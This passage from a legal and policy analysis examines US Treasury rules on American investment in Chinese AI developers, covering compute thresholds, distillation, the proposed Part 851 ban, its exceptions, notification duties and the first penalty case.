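Suppose a developer in Beijing distils an American model, using 5 × 10^24 operations to train its own model on the answers. That compute alone would make investment in the developer notifiable. But Treasury also wrote that the total for a model developed through "the transfer of knowledge from one model to another" would include the compute needed to train both. That description is close to the usual definition of distillation, though the passage doesn't use the word. If the American model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the Beijing model's total would be 5.5 × 10^25, and investment would be prohibited.

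The rule on distillation is much harder to apply than the rule on fine-tuning. The American company may never have published its model's training compute, so the Beijing developer might not know the figure. Treasury also didn't say how much knowledge has to move before the original model's compute counts. The rule clearly covers a developer that trained mostly on the American model's answers, but it's unclear whether it covers one that used them for 1 percent of its data. Nearly every developer that collects text from the web now picks up some that a model wrote, and Treasury can't have meant to add the compute of all those models. A developer that distilled a model without permission would also have good reason to hide that from an investor.

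The same reasoning would apply to stolen weights. If a Chinese company copied an American model that took more than 10^25 operations to train and sold a modified version, Part 850 would put that company in the prohibited class. If it ran the copy unmodified, it apparently wouldn't be developing anything, and investing in it might not be covered. Either way, the rule would apply only if the fund knew or had reason to know about the theft, which the company would be unlikely to disclose.

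### Where the compute test goes wrong

Even with honest figures, training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. It poorly captures improvements from at least two sources, synthetic data and new post-training techniques. The National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* reports that Treasury now cites both as reasons for abandoning the thresholds.

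Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. A developer might ask an older model for a trillion tokens of carefully worked mathematics. Writing text takes only the forward calculation, so a model with 40 billion active weights would use about 8 × 10^22 operations, a little over 2 percent of the Shanghai model's training compute. If the new text is better than what the developer could collect from the web, the new model improves much more than its compute would lead one to expect.

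Part 850 may not count even that small amount. The commenter who asked about aggregate compute also asked whether it included compute used to "generate inputs" for a system. Treasury addressed training the source models but not generating the data. If Treasury regarded the exercise as a transfer of knowledge, however, the older model's whole training run would count. One developer could therefore calculate two very different totals, and it isn't clear which is right.

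Post-training follows the main training run. In one common method, the model attempts many problems, software checks the answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Part 850 presumably counts this compute, since post-training is part of training the system. But the formula above doesn't include the compute used to generate the attempts, and a developer that publishes figures for its main run may not publish them for post-training. If the main run took 9 × 10^24 operations and post-training took a quarter as much, the total is about 1.1 × 10^25. An investor who saw only the first figure would report a prohibited purchase as a notifiable one.

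Whether a company does covered work generally depends on what it is doing when the investor buys. The fund therefore looks at models the developer has already trained or is working on, even though the fund's money will pay for the next one. If the Shanghai developer plans to use 3 × 10^25 operations next year, a purchase today can still require only notification. Treasury has said that a company can't escape the rule by raising American money specifically to start covered work, but a developer raising funds for general growth doesn't have to specify how it will spend the money.

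One commenter proposed a prohibition based on the computing clusters that developers need for the largest models, defined by theoretical capacity and the speed of the connections between chips. That would have helped with timing, since a company's cluster indicates what it can train next. It would also have helped identify who could run a large copied model, which can't be determined from the compute used in past training. Treasury said it needed more time and analysis, partly to avoid affecting clusters with ordinary commercial uses, and would consider something similar in a later update.

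### The proposed ban

Treasury's proposed Part 851 removes the thresholds. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that a covered investment would be prohibited if the company develops any AI system, regardless of the system's capabilities or purpose. The notifiable class for AI would disappear, along with the group of AI developers in which Americans can now invest freely.

Treasury's two main reasons are that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", and that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate". Synthetic data and post-training support the argument about thresholds. The argument about end uses also has some force, because a company that sells one general model to both hospitals and the army doesn't need to build a military version.

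Neither reason quite justifies a ban on everything. If no measure can separate advanced models from ordinary ones, Treasury must either let some advanced developers receive American money or deny it to many harmless ones. It chose the second, which makes sense if one advanced developer with American backers does far more damage than the loss of many ordinary investments. Treasury may well believe this, but the difficulty of measuring models is not evidence for it.

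The argument is also weaker for small models than for large ones. It is hard to tell whether a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train is less capable than one that took 2 × 10^25, but much easier to tell that a model that recognises diseased leaves isn't a frontier language model. Even if no single measure is enough, several together might sort most companies, with compute excluding the smallest systems and a test of abilities applied to the rest.

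The definition of an SI system is also broad. According to K&L Gates, it would include systems that generate content and systems that make predictions or decisions. Holland & Knight adds that it would extend to applications and tools that run on generative systems, such as software that lets a model act as an agent, and to physical machines, including industrial and humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

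Much of the expansion comes from the word "develop". A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of a third party's model would be a developer. Holland & Knight gives the example of a company that builds an agentic product (software that carries out tasks with some independence) on someone else's model. Under Part 850, that company isn't a developer if it doesn't modify the model itself. The Shanghai retailer's shopping assistant could therefore become an SI system that the retailer develops, even though the retailer has never trained a model.

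The proposal would also count "high-level oversight, direction, approval, conceptual input, or strategic planning" as developing. A holding company that approved a subsidiary's plan for a model could therefore be a developer even if it employed no engineers. According to the National Law Review, turning another party's designs into a finished product would also count, so a contract manufacturer might be a developer too.

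Holland & Knight finds only one express exception, for using a third party's off-the-shelf system "strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes". It would allow a company to configure or fine-tune the system as long as it doesn't sell or license the result. For example, a shipping company in Ningbo could fine-tune a bought model to plan its own routes. The condition about sales suggests that Treasury considers such use non-commercial, though the label seems odd for a shipping company's route planning. If the company then offered the planner to its customers, even free as part of its service, it might lose the exception.

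### Certainty and breadth

The ban would make the Shanghai case much easier. The fund couldn't invest because the company trains language models. Its lawyers wouldn't need to count tokens, guess how busy the chips were or ask whether the developer planned to sell to the police. Investors would no longer risk reaching the wrong answer from a developer's incomplete compute figure, and Treasury could penalise them without proving how much compute a Chinese company had used.

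That is a gain, but other cases would become doubtful. Under Part 850, the hardest compute cases are developers near 10^25 operations, and there can't be many of them. Under the proposal, the hardest cases would be companies that put someone else's model into an ordinary product. It could be unclear, for example, whether a washing-machine maker extends a model's capability by adding voice control, or whether a cloud company develops an SI system by selling access to a model it hasn't changed. There are far more companies like these, and most of their investors have never thought of themselves as AI investors. Rhodium Group, which calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad", also expects companies to face several layers of questions about whether they are covered.

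The proposed feedback procedure would help only a little. Holland & Knight says an investor could ask whether a deal was prohibited only once a binding document set out its main terms, and Treasury could decline to answer. The investor would therefore have to pay to negotiate a deal before learning whether it was allowed. The new exception for deals of up to $50,000 wouldn't help, because it applies only to notifiable transactions and no AI transactions would be notifiable.

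Holland & Knight expects the proposed ban to cover most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product. The diseased-leaf company would be one of them. Under Part 850, an American can buy a stake in it without filing a notice, as long as the company stays below the thresholds and avoids the listed uses. Treasury said in 2024 that it didn't want to capture civilian systems with no potential national security consequences, but the proposal would capture a great many of them.

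The ban would restrict large companies less. K&L Gates notes that the exception for publicly traded securities would remain substantively unchanged, so the ban would most affect private companies, venture deals, and stakes that come with governance rights. An American could still buy ordinary listed shares in a big Chinese AI company but could not put $20,000 into the leaf company. This result makes more sense if Treasury is mainly worried about the help that private investors give than if it only wants to keep money from the most capable developers.

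The proposal's breadth would have one practical advantage for American weights. Part 850's compute test doesn't seem to cover a company that obtains a copy of an American model and sells an agent built on it without changing the model. The proposal would cover that company, and an investor wouldn't need to find out where the model came from or how much compute its original developer used. But the ban would only deprive the company of American investment, and the company would keep its copy.

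Treasury "particularly welcomes feedback" on the ban and on alternatives that serve the same goal. It could adopt an alternative because the COINS Act authorises the Secretary to set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable technology, according to Newsroom America. For example, it could ban investment in any company that trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^23 operations and require notification for companies that build products on other people's models. Investors would still have to estimate compute, but only around the lower threshold, where a mistake would mean missing an investment in a small developer. Treasury would also learn of American investments in companies that build on other people's models, whereas a flat ban would prohibit those investments.

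## Intangible benefits: the help that comes with American money

The Treasury Department restricts American investment in Chinese AI largely because it thinks American investors bring more than money. The Shanghai developer could sell the same 8 percent to a Gulf fund and buy the same chips with the proceeds. In its 2024 rule, the department listed the intangible benefits it expects American investors to add: "enhanced standing and prominence, managerial assistance, access to investment and talent networks, market access" and an easier time raising more money.

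A well-known investor gives a start-up standing. If a famous Californian firm backs it, a cloud company may be readier to reserve chips for it, and an engineer may be readier to leave a secure job to join it. Managerial assistance could include advice on what to charge for using a model, or on how many chips to order a year ahead. An investor can also introduce the developer to other investors and to foreign customers, whose payments help fund the next training run. The investor's contacts among engineers may be the most valuable help, because few people have managed a very large training run and an investor who knows some of them can help the developer hire one.

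Treasury's list covers only help with running a business, not training methods or model weights. But Treasury used broader terms to explain why the rule applies even to foreigners while they are in the United States, saying they can pick up "knowledge, experience, networks, and other intangible assets" there that could benefit a Chinese company. It also refused to make an exception for the semiconductor industry, because American chip companies are often "well-positioned" to transfer intangible benefits. Chip companies are no better than venture funds at making introductions, so Treasury probably had technical help in mind as well.

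### Know-how and weights

Know-how is knowledge of how to build or run a system. For a language model, it includes knowing which web pages to discard, how much code to mix with ordinary text, how strongly to adjust the weights at each stage of training, and what to do when the model's errors suddenly jump. Developers learn much of this from training runs that went wrong.

A copy of the weights contains almost none of this know-how, because the file doesn't record the training data or the failed experiments. Know-how doesn't replace weights either, since a developer that has it must still pay for a training run, but it does make training cheaper. Suppose the Shanghai developer uses as much compute on experiments as on its final run. An engineer who can tell it in advance which half of the experiments will fail would save it a quarter of its total compute.

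Money, business help, know-how and weights could all reach a developer from abroad, but few investors have all four to give.

| Investor | Money | Business help | Know-how | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive fund | Yes | Little beyond its name | None | None |
| Venture partner on the board | Yes | A great deal | Some, mostly second-hand | Almost never |
| Company that builds models | Yes | Yes | A great deal | Its own |

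An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, usually in proportion to their size. Its managers may never speak to anyone at an AI developer it invests in, and they couldn't tell the developer how to train a model.

A venture partner who sits on the boards of several AI companies hears what they spend on training, which suppliers let them down, and sometimes which lines of research failed. Knowing which research failed is real know-how, though she would usually break a duty of confidence by repeating it. She is unlikely to have any company's model weights, because directors get reports and presentations, not model files. If she helps the developer hire an engineer from an American laboratory, the engineer will bring far more know-how than she could.

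An American company that builds its own models can offer every benefit in the table. Its engineers could save the developer months of work, and its weights are on its own servers. But it also has the strongest reason to keep both to itself. If it owns 5 percent of a Chinese competitor, it gets only five cents of every dollar its advice adds to the competitor's value, and it may lose customers to that competitor. Buying shares also wouldn't transfer its weights. To do that, it would have to put the model into a joint venture or license it under a separate contract.

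Treasury's reasoning is therefore strongest for venture investors, who have a lot of business help to give and good reason to give it, but who rarely have model weights. Few investors have weights, and none of the benefits Treasury lists is specific to those who do.

### Objections to the reasoning

One commenter told Treasury that the restrictions relied on unsupported assumptions about the Chinese government and Chinese businesses. Treasury replied by citing the finding in Biden's order that countries of concern "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" certain American investments, which would be true even if no country had exploited any yet. It gave no example of an American investor's help speeding up a Chinese weapon or surveillance system. Officials may have examples they can't publish, but the commenter could not examine them.

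Other commenters objected to the whole policy. One called it a departure from traditional American support for free capital flows, and another predicted that it would limit American innovation and destroy the global industrial supply chain. But one commenter wanted to deny companies that threaten national security any access to American investors. Treasury answered that the rule reached only a limited set of investments and the United States otherwise kept its open investment policy.

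The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for Part 850, doesn't let a president regulate exports of information. Another commenter argued that the rule did this in practice, because it sought to control access to expertise and professional networks. Treasury replied that the rule regulates transactions and not information, and that giving a company access to expertise or networks "is not a covered transaction".

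An American partner can introduce the Shanghai developer to engineers, advise it on prices and praise it in public without violating Part 850, as long as she doesn't buy into it or direct a prohibited purchase. The rule reduces such help only by removing her reason to give it. This probably works well for a venture partner, whose income depends on the value of her stakes, but less well for a consultant, who charges a fee and doesn't need shares. The legal objection is probably weaker against the proposed Part 851, because Congress directly authorised investment limits in the COINS Act.

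Several commenters asked for an exception for small stakes, arguing that they are usually passive. One suggested a limit of 5 percent of a company's equity, and another $10 million combined with 5 percent. Treasury refused because an investor with 4 percent can still have ample opportunity and incentive to help, and because an early-stage company may want an investor's endorsement and contacts as much as the cash. This reasoning is convincing for a start-up, where a small cheque from a well-known investor can determine whether others invest. It is less convincing for an established company in which $10 million buys a tiny fraction, but many such companies have listed shares, for which Treasury made a separate exception.

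### Buying shares in a listed developer

Part 850 has ten exceptions. Treasury proposed most of them because it considered the deals they cover less likely to transfer intangible benefits or otherwise raise security concerns. An exception lets an investor make a deal that would otherwise be prohibited, or skip the notice that would otherwise be required.

Suppose a Chinese developer has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and its shares trade in Hong Kong. An American pension fund buys 1 percent of the company on the exchange for $200 million. Part 850 would otherwise prohibit the purchase, but it makes an exception for any security that trades on an exchange or over the counter (between dealers) in any country. The fund can therefore buy the shares unless separate sanctions bar trading in them.

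Treasury assumes that people who buy shares on an exchange don't help the company. This is mostly right. The $200 million goes to whoever sold the shares, and the developer's managers may not know who bought them. The developer still benefits a little, because demand from Americans raises its share price, so it can raise more money when it issues new shares. A well-known fund's stake can also improve the developer's standing once the public learns about it.

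The assumption is weaker if the buyer is an American company that builds models. Such a company has know-how that the pension fund lacks, but the exception applies to both. Its engineers could advise the developer informally, and Part 850 would restrict neither the purchase nor the advice.

The exception doesn't apply if the investment gives the American investor rights in the developer beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". Those protections include the power to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy enough of any new shares to keep the same percentage of the company, but not a seat on the board.

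An investor also loses the exception if it gains the right to propose directors. A commenter pointed out that some places, including China, set the minimum stake for proposing directors of listed companies at 3 percent or less. The commenter asked Treasury either to treat this right as a standard protection or to let the exception stand until the investor used the right. Treasury refused both, because standard protections are defensive and proposing directors is not. If the minimum for the developer is 3 percent and the pension fund later buys another 2 percent, the fund gets the right to propose directors and loses the exception for that purchase, even if it never intends to propose anyone.

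Treasury was also stricter about shares that have not begun trading. If an American bank buys the developer's shares just before the company lists and plans to resell them to the public, the purchase is a covered transaction. Treasury reasoned that the bank gives the company both capital and the chance of better market access. A fund that buys the same shares after trading starts can use the exception.

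Treasury made two further exceptions for investors who are even more remote from the company. One is for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, provided that they don't give the holder a right to acquire equity or assets in the developer. The other is for shares in investment companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, such as index funds and mutual funds. When a commenter called the treatment of index funds a loophole, Treasury replied that it had deliberately excluded investments unlikely to transfer intangible benefits. That seems right, since someone saving for retirement through an index fund has no contact with the companies in it.

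Treasury was less consistent about similar funds. It refused to extend the exception to collective investment trusts, which banks run mainly for workplace retirement plans, partly because the Commission doesn't regulate them. Savers in these trusts are just as remote from the developer as those in an index fund. But Treasury extended the exception to business development companies, American funds that invest mainly in smaller businesses. US law requires these funds to offer significant managerial assistance to the companies they invest in, and Treasury lists managerial assistance as an intangible benefit.

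### Stakes in foreign funds

Americans who invest as limited partners in a foreign fund can use an exception if they commit no more than $2 million, counting any vehicles that invest alongside the fund. Treasury's draft had offered a choice between a limit of $1 million and a limit of half the fund's assets, with added conditions to keep the investor passive. No commenter preferred the $1 million limit. One commenter checked a random sample of 400 such investments and found that 255 exceeded $1 million.

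Treasury still rejected the limit based on the fund's assets. It argued that even a large American institution that gives no advice can make a Chinese company seem more legitimate and help it raise money. It doubled the $1 million limit, reasoning that smaller investors are less likely to improve a company's standing. That is often true, but the size of an investment is a poor measure of the investor's reputation or contacts. A well-known AI researcher who invests $1.5 million may help a developer's reputation and hiring more than an insurance company that invests $30 million.

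The exception also applies to an investment of any size if the fund promises beforehand, in a binding contract, not to use the American investor's capital for deals the rule would prohibit. The investor needs the same promise about notifiable deals to avoid reporting them. Treasury expects that an investor with such a promise will get no returns from the excluded deals, and so will have little reason to help those companies.

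One commenter called this a loophole unless the fund promised to keep all of its capital out of such deals. Suppose an American pension fund puts $100 million into a Hong Kong fund that has $400 million from other investors. The Hong Kong fund can buy a $40 million stake in the Shanghai developer with the other investors' money and use the pension fund's money for deals the others would otherwise have financed. It can also still tell the developer that a large American institution is among its backers, which is the benefit Treasury worried about when it rejected the limit based on the fund's assets. The promise removes the American investor's incentive to help, but the developer can benefit from the investor's name without any effort by the investor.

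### Buyouts, subsidiaries and earlier promises

An American investor may buy out a company's Chinese owners if the purchase covers everything they hold and the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Treasury reasoned that no Chinese owner would be left to receive any help.

That second condition excludes the Shanghai developer, which is registered and managed in China and would still be a covered foreign person even if an American bought every share. The exception is more useful for a company like the Singapore developer described earlier, when its Chinese owners held 55 percent. An American who bought that whole stake could qualify, unless a Shanghai unit still accounted for most of the company's spending. Two commenters wanted Treasury to allow smaller purchases that bring Chinese ownership below half. Treasury refused because a company with a 51 percent American owner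 and a 49 percent Chinese owner closely resembles a joint venture.

A buyout stops the company from passing help to Chinese owners. But the sellers leave with the American buyer's money and everything they know about training models, and Part 850 puts no condition on what they do next, so they could start another developer in Shanghai.

The exception for dealings within a company lets an American parent keep funding a foreign subsidiary it controls if the money supports work the rule doesn't cover, or maintains covered work the subsidiary was doing before 2 January 2025. These subsidiaries clearly receive intangible help. An American company that runs a model laboratory in Shanghai probably gives it more managers, contacts and know-how than any outside investor would give a start-up. Treasury had a different reason for this exception. It wanted to avoid disrupting existing businesses, and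 was somewhat reassured by the parent's control. It refused to extend the exception to affiliates that the American investor doesn't control, because help given to them could end up with government authorities.

A parent company that controls a laboratory doesn't control what its staff have learned, and an engineer who trained models there can take that knowledge to a Chinese competitor. The main safeguard is that the parent can't use the exception to start new covered work. But it isn't clear from the rule's text whether a laboratory that used 10^24 operations to train a model in 2024 is maintaining the same work if it uses 10^26 in 2026.

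The exception for earlier promises exists because Treasury thought it unfair to penalise investors for commitments they had already made. Investors in private funds usually promise a sum and pay it in instalments as the fund finds deals. If an American endowment made a binding promise of $50 million to a Hong Kong fund in 2024, it can still pay an instalment in 2026 that the fund uses to invest in a Chinese developer. The endowment brings the same money and standing as it would with a newer promise. Treasury first proposed to cover only promises made before Biden signed his order on 9 August 2023, then moved the date to 2 January 2025 after comments. The preamble limits the exception to promises made to funds and similar vehicles, so an investor who signed a contract with the developer itself in December 2024 and completed the purchase in February 2025 can't use it.

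### Lenders, employees and allies

An American bank that lends as part of a group of banks may receive voting shares in a Chinese developer if the loan goes wrong, provided that it can't act against the borrower on its own and isn't the group's agent. One commenter argued that a lender can take control to protect its money without giving the borrower any intangible benefits. Treasury agreed that this could happen but thought that lenders with more control were more likely to provide such benefits. It limited the exception to banks because they normally sell the shares to recover the loan rather than run the business.

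The exception for employees fits Treasury's reasoning least well. People who work for a Chinese developer may accept shares or share options as pay, so an American engineer could leave a leading American laboratory, join the Shanghai developer and receive shares for her work without making a covered transaction. She would bring the know-how that a venture partner lacks. Removing the exception would achieve little, though, because working for the developer isn't a covered transaction either, and the company could pay her in cash. Whether she may use what she learned in her old job depends on other laws, such as those on trade secrets and export controls.

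Treasury can also exempt some deals that involve a country with its own controls on outbound investment. The Secretary must first designate the country and identify the types of deal for which its government's measures are likely to be adequate. Treasury said it would consider whether the country can prohibit such investments or require notice of them, how effectively it uses those powers, and whether it controls exports of sensitive technology. Some commenters feared that foreign competitors would gain an advantage if their governments' rules were weaker. This could happen because Treasury doesn't require identical rules, but the Secretary can withdraw a designation.

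### The proposed exceptions

Dechert expects the proposed Part 851 to largely preserve the main exceptions for passive investors. According to National Law Review (2026), the exception for registered funds would not change in substance, but limited partners would face a heavier compliance burden. Treasury would drop the exception for business development companies, which conflicts with its concern about managerial assistance. The AI ban would mainly affect deals such as venture investments and stakes with governance rights, which are also the most likely to bring intangible benefits.

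National Law Review's summary of the same proposal lists new exceptions for bank lending, underwriting and investments of up to $50,000. Part 850 already doesn't cover ordinary bank loans. In 2024, Treasury declined to list activities like these as exceptions because that could mislead investors about what the rule covered. The underwriting exception may matter more, since Treasury insisted that year that a bank that buys shares to bring a company to market gives it both capital and market access. An exception for such purchases would be hard to reconcile with that view, unless Treasury attaches conditions that limit the bank's role.

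The $50,000 exception gives no relief to AI investments, because it only waives the notice requirement and Holland & Knight finds no notifiable class for AI in the proposal. An American could put $40,000 into a Chinese chip company in the notifiable class without filing anything, but couldn't put the same amount into a private Chinese AI developer. Treasury argued in 2024 that a small investment can bring a lot of help. That would support refusing relief for AI, but it applies equally to the chip company.

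## Notification, penalties and what Treasury learns

The Shanghai developer's largest model took about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train, so the Delaware fund may buy its 8 percent stake but has to notify Treasury. Suppose the fund pays $24 million and closes the deal on 1 December 2026. Under Treasury's 2024 rule, it has 30 calendar days after closing, until 31 December, to file a notice online. The developer doesn't have to file or sign anything.

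The fund may file before closing, but it must update the notice within the same 30 days if the facts have materially changed. The fund might receive only an electronic acknowledgement in response.

An American parent files for the foreign companies it controls. An investor that learns only after closing that a company was covered must file within 30 days of finding out, even if the rule prohibits the deal. It has to explain why it didn't know earlier and describe the checks it made. Treasury can still conclude that the investor knew, or should have known, before closing.

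### What the fund has to report

Most of the notice concerns the deal and who owns and runs the developer. The fund gives the price, its commercial reasons for buying, its votes and board seats after the purchase, and any agreement to invest more later. It also names the developer's ultimate owner and every director, officer and other manager.

The fund has to tell Treasury much less about the model. It must describe the work that brings the developer under the rule, and briefly describe the known uses and users of the developer's products. A notice could probably satisfy this by reporting that the company trained a language model with more than 10^23 operations and sells it to banks. Treasury doesn't specifically ask for the compute figure, the number of chips or the source of the training data. Investors in chip companies must report the technology node, roughly the generation of the manufacturing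 process, but AI investors don't have to report any equivalent technical detail.

The supporting documents may be more useful than the notice. The fund must keep its due diligence papers, contracts and any pitch decks for ten years, and give them to Treasury on request. In a pitch deck, a developer tells investors what it has built, how many chips it can get and what it wants to train next. It is also a sales document, so officials would have to allow for some exaggeration.

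If the fund can't answer a question on the form, it must explain why and describe its efforts to find out. Treasury can ask follow-up questions, demand reports under oath and issue subpoenas. These powers work well against a fund in California but are hard to use against a developer in Shanghai, so Treasury mostly learns what the developer chose to tell its investor.

Treasury ordinarily can't publish the notice, but can share it with Congress, other US agencies and allied governments if it matters to their national security analysis. An export control official could therefore check the names of the developer's managers against those in a chip-smuggling case.

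### About 100 notices in 21 months

In its October 2026 proposal, the Treasury Department reports about 100 notifications for semiconductors and AI combined in roughly 21 months, or fewer than five a month. The investors who filed included venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual entrepreneurs.

This number is small compared with the official forecast. In 2024 Treasury expected 318 potentially covered deals a year, or about 560 over the same period. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a potentially covered deal can turn out to be prohibited, excepted or outside the rule. But the gap is wide, possibly because investors gave up on Chinese AI and chips, changed their deals so that the rule no longer covered them, or failed to file. Treasury evidently suspects that some failed to file, since it has been monitoring investments that it thinks may have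 been prohibited or not reported.

Treasury has also published answers to more than 50 frequently asked questions, and sometimes changes them. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) describes new answers from 23 December 2025 that withdrew some earlier guidance on publicly traded shares.

### The first penalty

By May 2025 Treasury was already pursuing possible violations, according to Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025). Treasury did not announce its first penalty until 7 October 2026.

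Amidi, LLC is the American parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley venture firm that backs early-stage companies. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix. Noematrix develops what Treasury calls embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine such as a robot. Amidi was required to notify Treasury by 19 May 2025 but didn't, and Treasury fined it $200,000 in July 2026.

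The investment itself seems to have been legal. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that Treasury's announcement concerns the missing notice and gives no sign that the rule prohibited the deal. Treasury didn't explain which test made the deal notifiable. The most likely reason is that the rule requires notice of investments in AI for controlling robots, regardless of training compute.

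According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), Treasury attributed the discovery to its "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts" and didn't elaborate. The case shows that Treasury can find a very small deal made by a Chinese subsidiary, but not how many such deals it misses.

### How large a penalty can be

The maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum. The fixed sum is $250,000 in the rule's text, and Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives the inflation-adjusted figure as $377,700.

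Twice Amidi's investment was $184,956, which was less than the fixed sum, so the fixed sum was the maximum penalty. Treasury imposed a little over half of that. The fixed sum sets the maximum only for deals below $188,850. If the Delaware fund failed to report its $24 million purchase, the maximum would be $48 million. The same formula applies to missing notices and prohibited purchases, so an investor who carelessly fails to report a legal deal could in theory be fined as much as one who made a prohibited deal of the same size.

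The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists the factors Treasury weighs, including the harm to national security, whether the violation was careless or deliberate, how senior the responsible people were, and whether the investor came forward. A voluntary disclosure generally earns no credit if someone else has already reported the conduct, or if an employee reports it without senior management's approval, so a firm that finds a missed filing has reason to report it before one of its staff does. Treasury can also refer wilful violations to the Justice Department, and a conviction carries up to 20 years in prison.

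Treasury can also force divestment, but only for prohibited deals. It couldn't have made Amidi's fund sell its stake merely because Amidi hadn't filed.

Suppose the Delaware fund had known that the Shanghai model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train and bought newly issued shares anyway. Treasury could order it to sell. If the only quick buyer were a fund in Shanghai offering $10 million, the American investors would lose $14 million, on top of any fine. The developer would keep the $24 million, because the fund would be selling its shares to another investor, and would also keep any engineers the fund had helped it hire. The rule also allows Treasury to "nullify" a prohibited transaction, which might mean ordering the developer to repay the money, but a Chinese company with no American assets could ignore the order. Divestment punishes the investor and ends its incentive to help the developer,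 but it does little to undo the help already given. The penalties therefore work mainly by deterring such investments.

### Feedback, tips and a public database

The proposed Part 851 would change when Treasury hears about deals and from whom. Treasury now usually learns of a deal from a notice filed after closing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the COINS Act requires Treasury to offer non-binding feedback. An investor would ask for it before closing, so Treasury could learn of a planned purchase that it would want to stop.

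Investors can choose whether to ask Treasury about a deal. Those who expect an unwelcome answer do better not to ask, because it is hard to claim ignorance after a warning. Treasury would therefore probably hear mostly about the deals that worry it least.

Tips, by contrast, can come from people the investor would prefer to keep quiet. Treasury already takes tips about violations of Part 850, and under the proposal it would also take them about whether a company is covered. A former employee might know who really runs the Singapore developer. But a competitor might submit false evidence to cut the developer off from American money, so Treasury would have to check what it received.

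Treasury may also start paying for tips under a separate April 2026 proposal from its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Rule Implementing Treasury Whistleblower Incentives And Anti-Retaliation Protections* (2026) explains that informants could receive 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million, including penalties under the outbound rule. An informant in the Amidi case would have received nothing. For all but small deals, the maximum penalty for a single violation is twice the deal's value, so an investment would have to exceed $500,000 before reporting one violation could earn an award. Many early investments in start-ups are smaller than that, and these are also the deals Treasury is least likely to read about in the news.

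A public database of covered companies would let Treasury share information with investors. Lawyers disagree about whether Congress required one. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) says the COINS Act requires a database, while Skadden says the Act authorizes publishing a list. The proposal mentions a database only as a possibility.

A database would spare investors a lot of work on the companies it included, and nobody could buy into a listed company and claim ignorance. But investors could wrongly assume that an unlisted company had been cleared, when Treasury might not have examined it yet. A listed developer would also learn that it needed to change its ownership or structure to attract American money, though the proposed test of who directs a company would make cosmetic changes less effective.

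### What a filing reveals about Chinese models

Treasury can learn from a good notice and its supporting papers that a developer exists, who runs it, roughly how much compute it has used, who its customers are and what it plans to build. For a young private company that publishes little, this may be more than the US government could easily get elsewhere.

However, Treasury learns least about the most important developers. Investors can't legally buy into a private company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, so Treasury normally receives a notice about such a company only when an investor discovers after closing that it bought into one. Americans can also buy ordinary listed shares in the largest Chinese developers without filing anything. The notices therefore mostly describe companies whose models are covered by the rule but fall below the threshold for a ban.

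A notice also goes out of date. The fund has to correct errors in it and supply information it couldn't get earlier, but it doesn't have to report what the developer does next. If the Shanghai developer trains a model ten times as large in 2027, the fund will tell Treasury only if Treasury asks or the fund buys more shares.

The investor doesn't specifically have to report where a model came from, including whether the developer trained it from scratch, started from published weights or holds a copy of someone else's unpublished ones. The closest item in the notification is a request for "any other relevant information" about the company and its covered work. A fund that knew the model was stolen would arguably have to disclose it there, and concealing a material fact from Treasury is itself a violation. But a developer with stolen weights would be foolish to tell an American investor, and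 an investor who found out would more likely walk away than close the deal and report it.

An analyst might still notice that a developer's resources don't match its model. Suppose the notice and pitch deck describe a model that, judging by its size, took about 8 × 10^24 operations to train. Chips averaging 6 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 3.7 million chip-hours to do that, which would cost about $7 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the company had raised only $3 million before the American fund invested, somebody else probably paid for most of the training.

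That would be a reason to ask questions, but not evidence of theft. The company might have fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, used free chips from a local government, or exaggerated to impress investors. To tell a stolen model from a downloaded one, the government would need to examine the weights or hear from someone who had handled them, and an outside investor seldom has the weights. An engineer who left the developer could know whether they were stolen, so Treasury is more likely to learn of a theft from a tip than from a notice.

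If Treasury adopts the proposal as written, ordinary AI notices will stop, because no AI investment will be notifiable. This would have little effect on weight security, since the notices were never designed to detect copied models. The larger effect would be on Treasury's general knowledge of Chinese AI companies, because American investors would no longer report on the developers they had bought into. Treasury would depend more on its own monitoring and on information others volunteered.

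## Deals that could carry US weights to a Chinese developer

Treasury is unlikely to learn of a stolen model from an investor's notice, but the outbound rule does cover some ordinary business deals through which an American company could knowingly give model weights to a Chinese developer.

Suppose a company in Seattle has trained a closed model, one whose weights it does not release. The model has 500 billion weights and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. At two bytes per weight, the weights fill a one-terabyte file. That file, or access to it, could reach China through any of five deals.

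| Deal | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) | Main other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Seattle company puts the weights into a joint venture with a Chinese company | Prohibited if the venture will modify the model | Prohibited, even if the partners form no new company | Export controls, which no longer list weights |
| It opens a subsidiary in China that holds the weights | Prohibited if the subsidiary will modify the model, not covered if it only runs it | Probably prohibited either way | Export controls, and Chinese law on the other side |
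| One investor sits on its board and a Chinese developer's | Covers the purchase of shares but not the board seat | Bans new purchases but not the seat | Confidentiality, trade secret and antitrust law |
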